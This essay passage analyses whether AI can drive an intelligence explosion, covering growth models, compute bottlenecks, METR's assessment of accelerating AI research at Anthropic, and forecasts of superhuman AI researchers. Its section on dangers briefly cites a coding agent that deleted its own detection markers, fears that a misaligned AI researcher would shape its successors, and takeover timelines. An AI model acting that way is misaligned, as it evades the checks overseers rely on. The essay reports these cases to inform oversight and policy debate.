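When AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the whole project runs 3.6 times as fast, and making the AI faster can't raise that above 5 times. Automating more of the work raises the limit to 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%.

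Some of the remaining work may be hard to automate. Salvaggio describes a 2026 study in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could engineer an experiment, but they kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed. If choosing hypotheses and deciding when to start over remain human jobs, they could slow the whole process, even if they take little of a researcher's time today.

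The fivefold limit also assumes that a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a more flexible formula. If AI can do a share a of the tasks and has unlimited computing, research output can rise by a factor of at most

(1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 it can't, and automating 80% gives the familiar limit of five. At σ = 0.61, the value in Tadepalli's main calculation, the limit is about 62. Cheap automated testing might, for example, let a team try a hundred ideas instead of waiting for its best scientist to pick three.

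The automated share can also grow as AI improves, so Tadepalli derives two conditions for lasting acceleration. The amount of research AI gets out of each unit of computing has to grow quickly enough, and the share of work that only people can do has to shrink quickly enough. Each condition has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. The estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22).

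Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Most of the uncertainty that more data could remove is about how fast efficiency is improving. Acceleration never lasted in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved slowest, but it lasted in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten.

The high figure for capability is somewhat doubtful. It comes from METR's measurements of the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete half the time, where length is the time the tasks take people. Progress on such tasks may be a poor guide to progress on the judgement that the agents in Salvaggio's example lacked.

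### Whether research needs more computers

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Someone who invents a training method has to test it, and a million AI researchers could run no more large experiments than a thousand people with the same fixed stock of computers.

Economists express this with a formula that combines research labour L and computing for experiments C. If both start at 1 and have equal weight,

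S = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers the case where ρ is −0.2. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress only about 30 times as fast. At ρ = −1, the formula limits the speedup to a factor of 2. A 30-fold limit would rule out endless acceleration but still allow an enormous change.

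*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether computing can replace labour in AI research, using data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between the two from 2014 to 2024. As computing got cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose. This suggests that computing and labour can replace each other, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, well above the threshold of 1.

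But frontier models also grew, so an experiment at close to full size needed more computing. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The two estimates use the same 27 data points, and both assume that research computing was always a third of training computing, so they can't settle the question.

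Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assume a middle case in which more labour always helps, but with diminishing returns. They estimate that about two thirds of research spending goes on computing. Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding computing would then raise S by only 26%, and the effective r would be a third of its usual value. Their figures for OpenAI's growth and for software progress (about threefold a year) give an r of about 0.96 before this correction and 0.32 after it.

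Software may be improving much faster than that. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold, the same calculation gives an r of about 2.0 before the correction and 0.7 after it. Even fiftyfold would raise the corrected figure only to about 1.1. On these assumptions, how the calculation treats computing matters as much as how fast software improves.

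Researchers' guesses suggest a weaker bottleneck than Ho and Whitfill's weights do. Davidson and Houlden report that AI researchers interviewed for AI 2027, a published forecast scenario, thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. Ho and Whitfill's weights imply a slowdown of 60% to 80%, for values of λ between 0.6 and 1. AI researchers might also need less computing power for the same progress if they ran smaller experiments, chose them better and caught bugs before running them.

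Davidson and Houlden add that extra computing hasn't let companies run more experiments at close to full size, because the full size kept growing. Software improved even though the number of these experiments stayed roughly the same for years. If these are the experiments that matter, a fixed stock of computers would slow progress less than it seems.

However, some of the software progress may have come from the growth of the models. Epoch AI's newsletter describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computing to reach the same result in a small training run, and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. As companies train bigger models, the growing savings from one old invention can therefore look like a series of new ones. With a fixed stock of computers, that source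 of progress would run out.

The experiment was tiny by current standards, so applying its results to large models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Better training data probably explains much of the progress too, and AI might keep improving data without more computers. The newsletter concludes that a software explosion is less likely than its author had thought, but still possible.

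Time could limit progress even with plenty of computers. Ho and Whitfill point out that some experiments have to wait for the results of others, whereas the Jones model has no hard limit on how much research can happen at once. Training new models also takes time. In one version of their model, Davidson and Houlden put some software gains towards shortening training runs, and the results barely changed.

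All of this concerns acceleration from software alone. But companies are still adding computers, and better AI could bring in the revenue to buy more. That would make acceleration easier to sustain than the fixed-computer estimates suggest.

### How strong the feedback is now

People still do part of the research, so the feedback doesn't yet work as it would under full automation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its present strength by splitting it into links. If a 1% improvement in algorithms makes models 0.8% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability makes new discoveries come 0.5% faster, the loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Because the links multiply, one weak link can hold back a loop whose other links are strong. The existing stock of ideas also affects how fast new ones come, which the Jones model represents with the exponent 1 − β. If that effect is 0.5, adding it gives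 a total of 0.9, just short of the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. This rough estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the figure is rising. Even if it reached 15%, the acceleration might be temporary, because computing, data or human labour could become the next bottleneck.

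### Yudkowsky's case for high returns and Thorstad's case against

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky, argued for high returns using evidence from chess programs, human evolution and economic growth. Davidson and Houlden summarise its forecast as an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds". Yudkowsky argues that natural selection turned brains like a chimpanzee's into human ones without the improvements becoming dramatically harder to find. He also objects to treating past research as a guide, because the researchers' brains stayed the same while their products improved.

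This is a good objection to Bloom and colleagues' figures. Doubling an economy's research staff doesn't make each researcher smarter, but better AI might increase both the number of researchers and their ability. Davidson and Houlden try to quantify this with their first adjustment. The argument from evolution is less direct. Producing a better brain doesn't make natural selection any better at finding the next improvement, so the history of brains is evidence about how hard improvements are to find, but not about what happens when the thing being improved takes over the search.

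In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the claim of sustained acceleration needs far better evidence than anyone has offered. He reasons that good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and hardware eventually meets physical limits. He adds that exponential growth in computing has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists François Chollet among critics who expect diminishing returns or more fundamental limits to prevent a rapid intelligence explosion.

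How progress looks in the chess example depends partly on the units. If each doubling of computing adds the same number of rating points, progress is linear when measured in points and exponential when measured in computing. The growth model needs a third unit, the amount of research an AI can do. If software that is ten times as efficient produces an AI that is only slightly better at research, Thorstad's point holds. But the same efficiency could allow ten times as many copies to run, and together they would do more research unless experiments or human decisions held them up.

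Thorstad argues more convincingly against a long acceleration than a short one. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r also falls as software approaches its limits, so even an explosion that starts with r above 1 eventually slows. They estimate that those limits are between 6 and 16 factors of ten away, but this is largely guesswork. An acceleration that ended after three factors of ten would support Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth and still transform AI.

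### What the self-editing experiments can measure

Experiments such as AIDE² measure changes in A for one part of an AI system, because a better result with the same model and budget means more useful work from the same resources. The SelfSearch agent that solved the same tasks for 38.5% less money could solve about 1.6 times as many on the same budget, or roughly 0.7 of a doubling. However, the tasks were software repairs, not research.

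Most published gains are in units that don't fit the model. For example, nobody knows how many doublings the rise in AIDE²'s grades represents. To find out, the researchers could give the starting agent larger budgets until its grades matched the final agent's. If it needed four times as much money, A would have doubled twice.

With gains in those units, researchers could estimate β from a run with a fixed improver. At constant effort, each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last, so if the first took 20 proposals and the second took 40, β would be 1. To estimate λ, they could run one, two and four copies of the same improver in parallel and compare the pace of progress. The published runs are too short and too noisy to estimate either number with much confidence.

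A third measurement would test the assumption that S rises in proportion to A. An agent that does twice as much work on ordinary tasks may not be twice as good at improving agents. If S grew only with the square root of A, doubling A would raise S by 41%, and acceleration would require an r above 2 instead of above 1. Only a swap test between old and new improvers can measure this, and the ignition test in AIDE² was inconclusive.

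Self-editing agents could also help with the debate about computing. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many useful innovations they find. This would be easier with AI agents than with people, because every budget could go to an identical agent. But the results would apply to small experiments, and the dispute is mainly about large ones.

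Even precise values from these experiments would describe only the search for better scaffolds around a frozen model. Better training methods might be easier or harder to find than better scaffolds. The experiments also don't measure what share of AI research can proceed without people. A scaffold loop can therefore level off, as the hyperagents did, whether r for AI research as a whole is above or below 1.

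## What laboratories and forecasters claim, and their evidence

The growth model needs a figure for how much AI speeds up AI research as a whole, and only the companies doing that research have the data. Their statements are hard to compare because they define recursive self-improvement differently. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that some companies use the term whenever AI contributes to a better model, while others use it only when AI makes the improvements fully autonomously.

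When people do research with AI's help, they choose the questions and judge the results, and AI shortens the work in between. A better model shortens it further, so there is some feedback, but the human share of the work limits the total speed-up. In a closed loop, each model would do the research for the next one without waiting for people. Either arrangement could double a company's rate of progress, so the size of a speed-up doesn't show whether the loop is closed.

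### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Salvaggio says Anthropic commissioned the work, but METR took no payment other than free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

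METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The published calculation uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the higher figure would be more accurate.

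Data from the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased internal models rule out that reading. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably helped it begin in late 2025.

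Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which could redact anything non-public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It did so to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it also includes the reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version.

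The estimate is therefore expert testimony that others cannot reproduce. METR discloses that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Even the hidden evidence wasn't decisive, since much of it had several plausible interpretations.

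METR did not find a closed loop. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra points out that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than it speeds up progress. A model's capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms, and METR found no speedup in compute growth. For overall progress to double in speed, algorithms now have to improve three times as fast if the two used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute.

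Better algorithms depend on both labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that output rises with the square root of each, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the present figure would have to be higher still, perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

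The agreement between 10 and 12 is weak evidence because the result depends heavily on which METR figure is used. If compute and algorithms contribute equally, METR's low figure of 1.3 would require about 2.6 times the labour, before allowing for easy ideas running out, and its high figure of 3 would require 25 times. Staff reports are weak evidence as well. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey on AI use and criticised its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low at that point, but found the company's evidence for this inadequate.

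If the doubling is real, it is evidence against the tightest computing bottleneck in the growth model, under which unlimited labour could at most double the pace of software progress. An acceleration near 1.3 would still be compatible with that bottleneck.

### What the companies say about their own research

Anthropic's figures on automation are consistent with people working with AI's help. International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026) reports that in August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that Claude leads 26% of the company's R&D. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

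If the 26% is also a share of working time, making that work instantaneous without speeding up the rest would make research 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. Tadepalli's formula, which lets quick tasks make up for slow ones, would allow a speedup of about 2.2 times. Both are far below Cotra's tenfold labour gain, so most of that gain would have to come from people getting help with the work they still lead.

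Anthropic also has a policy threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra, the company crosses this threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, although Anthropic thought its own central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

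By November, the company had stated in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. A threshold of exactly 2 is hard to apply to a quantity that could be 1.5 or 2.8, which is a good reason to publish the estimate and its range instead of a yes-or-no answer.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028. Elon Musk said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as xAI improved its Grok models. In October, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) covered a report on how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are working towards self-improving AI while warning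 of its dangers.

Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI could close the loop. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes asking agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the best achieved 15% of the human-made method's improvement. These are early results on a single invention, and companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Still, the results suggest that agents are much further from inventing new methods than from speeding up the people who do.

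### The case for 2027

On November 10, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change.

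They reached the first date in several ways.

| Method | What it assumes will continue | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent improvement in AI's skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Automation levels | The rise in the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports | The growth in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own account | Mid-2028 |
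| Speed-up per index point | The growing effect of each extra point of capability on research | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model | The simulated futures in which AI has sped progress up 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods require only that progress continue at its recent pace, without any further speedup from AI. A date in 2027 therefore doesn't depend on a closed loop or on r being above 1, but what happens after that date does.

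The methods are less independent than they look in a table, because they draw heavily on data from one company. If METR overestimated the acceleration or Anthropic's staff exaggerate their gains, several of the dates would all shift later.

The February date deserves the least confidence. To get it, Lifland and colleagues discarded the simulations that didn't match METR's estimate. Even under the model's most aggressive assumptions, the chance of a speed-up this large by November had been less than 4%, so the forecast relies on rare runs of a model that had just failed a test. When they also required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later. They call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary.

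### How earlier forecasts fared

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), the group's best-known forecast, is a scenario in which AI automates its own research during 2027. The forecasters later added to it that 2027 had been their single most likely year, but that their median dates were somewhat later. This matters for judging them, because a forecaster can consider one year the most likely and still think a later date more likely than not.

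*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. With data up to July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75%. Those averages included measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The group estimated that AI's own boost to progress was at one point only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. METR's figure implies that AI's effect on the pace of progress is now five months ahead of the scenario. Either that effect grew very quickly in 2026 or one of the estimates is very wrong.

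The dates have moved several times. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from new measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and cut his estimate of how long a task an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one. In August, less than three months before the sharp revision, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt somewhat more confident in them.

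Others underestimated the speed-up too. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz did not expect people to be surprised, because Anthropic had estimated a factor of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's assessment. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

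### What sceptics dispute

Salvaggio's question about what the "self" is applies well to METR's findings. Anthropic as a whole, with its people, models and computers, has sped up. The company can improve its models faster every year even if none of them can improve itself.

Salvaggio also doubts that benchmark gains extend to the skills research needs. Many of these gains come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model to produce more of the kind of text that led to answers a program checked and found correct. This works well for code and mathematics, but no program can immediately mark a choice of hypothesis right or wrong. METR accepts part of this argument, since it limits its estimate to well-specified tasks and calls the link to broader ability uncertain.

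This is a good objection to forecasts that treat a benchmark index as a measure of research ability. It is weaker against the claim that AI already speeds up research, because researchers spend much of their day writing code and running experiments whose results a program can check.

Salvaggio also worries that agents running on the same trained model will converge on the same ideas. The smaller loops have this problem too, and keeping a varied population of programs helped. But people decided how to preserve that variety, and doing the same for a company's choice of research directions is much harder.

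John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that a kind of recursive self-improvement has gone on for years, because people use each generation of models to help write the code for the next. He thinks experiments in which AI trains AI, such as Karpathy's, have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks, thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps and cites AI's rising share of the research at Anthropic. The low score on Epoch AI's invention test supports Thickstun's view for the models tested, while the trend Aguirre cites concerns tasks that people have already defined.

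The two sides may not agree quickly even with more data. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, describes a 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how far AI research could be automated, and links the disagreement to their assumptions. An expert who assumes that judgement will remain the bottleneck can accept all of METR's figures and still expect progress to level off.

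### Which dangers and benefits need acceleration

People could lose their understanding of AI-written code even if progress never sped up again. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, mostly by directing and reviewing Claude's work. If total review time had stayed the same, each line would get an eighth as much attention. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers have to read the code even when it is poor. AI can help review it, but the reviewing model may miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code.

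Faults can also pass to successors as soon as one model's work goes into the next, however fast or slow progress is. EURISKO's H59 and the coding agent that deleted its own detection markers show how a search can reward a fault and so preserve it. Lifland and colleagues fear this on a much larger scale. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher (make it reliably pursue what its developers intend), and that a misaligned one would build its own successors. Slower progress would not remove the fault, but it would give people longer to find it.

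Whether people can review changes in time depends on the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out sixteen weeks after that date. If the pace doubled, a company would make thirty-two weeks of progress at the old rate in that time. Reviewers could catch up by starting earlier or hiring more people if the pace then held steady, but if it kept rising, more and more would change during a review of any fixed length.

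The most alarming timelines depend on AI progress becoming far faster than it is today. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Cotra calculates that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Theft would be a danger even without that acceleration. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps its weights.

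Most of the claimed benefits don't depend on acceleration. Technology executives promise advances in science and medicine, and a capable model could bring those whether it arrived quickly or slowly. A search with a fixed improver already saves Google computing capacity. Acceleration would bring such benefits sooner but leave less time to catch mistakes.

OpenAI says recursive self-improvement could also help align models with human values. That is possible, but safety research would have to speed up at least as much as the research that makes models more powerful. METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

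### Proposals to slow the research

Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for US regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. Christiano also calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

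The companies' positions are more conditional. Anthropic has proposed a way for rival laboratories and governments to verify a coordinated slowdown, and says it would take part if its competitors verifiably did. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI says any decision to go ahead must depend on keeping human control and on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks".

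How urgent a pause is depends on the forecasts. If a superhuman AI researcher is a year away, waiting for better evidence could use up most of the time left to act, but if it is ten years away, pausing now would delay useful work for a smaller gain in safety. Mowshowitz argues that an adequate plan must work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027.

On either timetable, it would be worthwhile to review AI-written code more closely, test for inherited faults, protect model weights better and allow independent access to the evidence behind companies' claims. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give lawmakers the unredacted assessment, so that they could judge METR's 80% figure by the evidence that persuaded METR.
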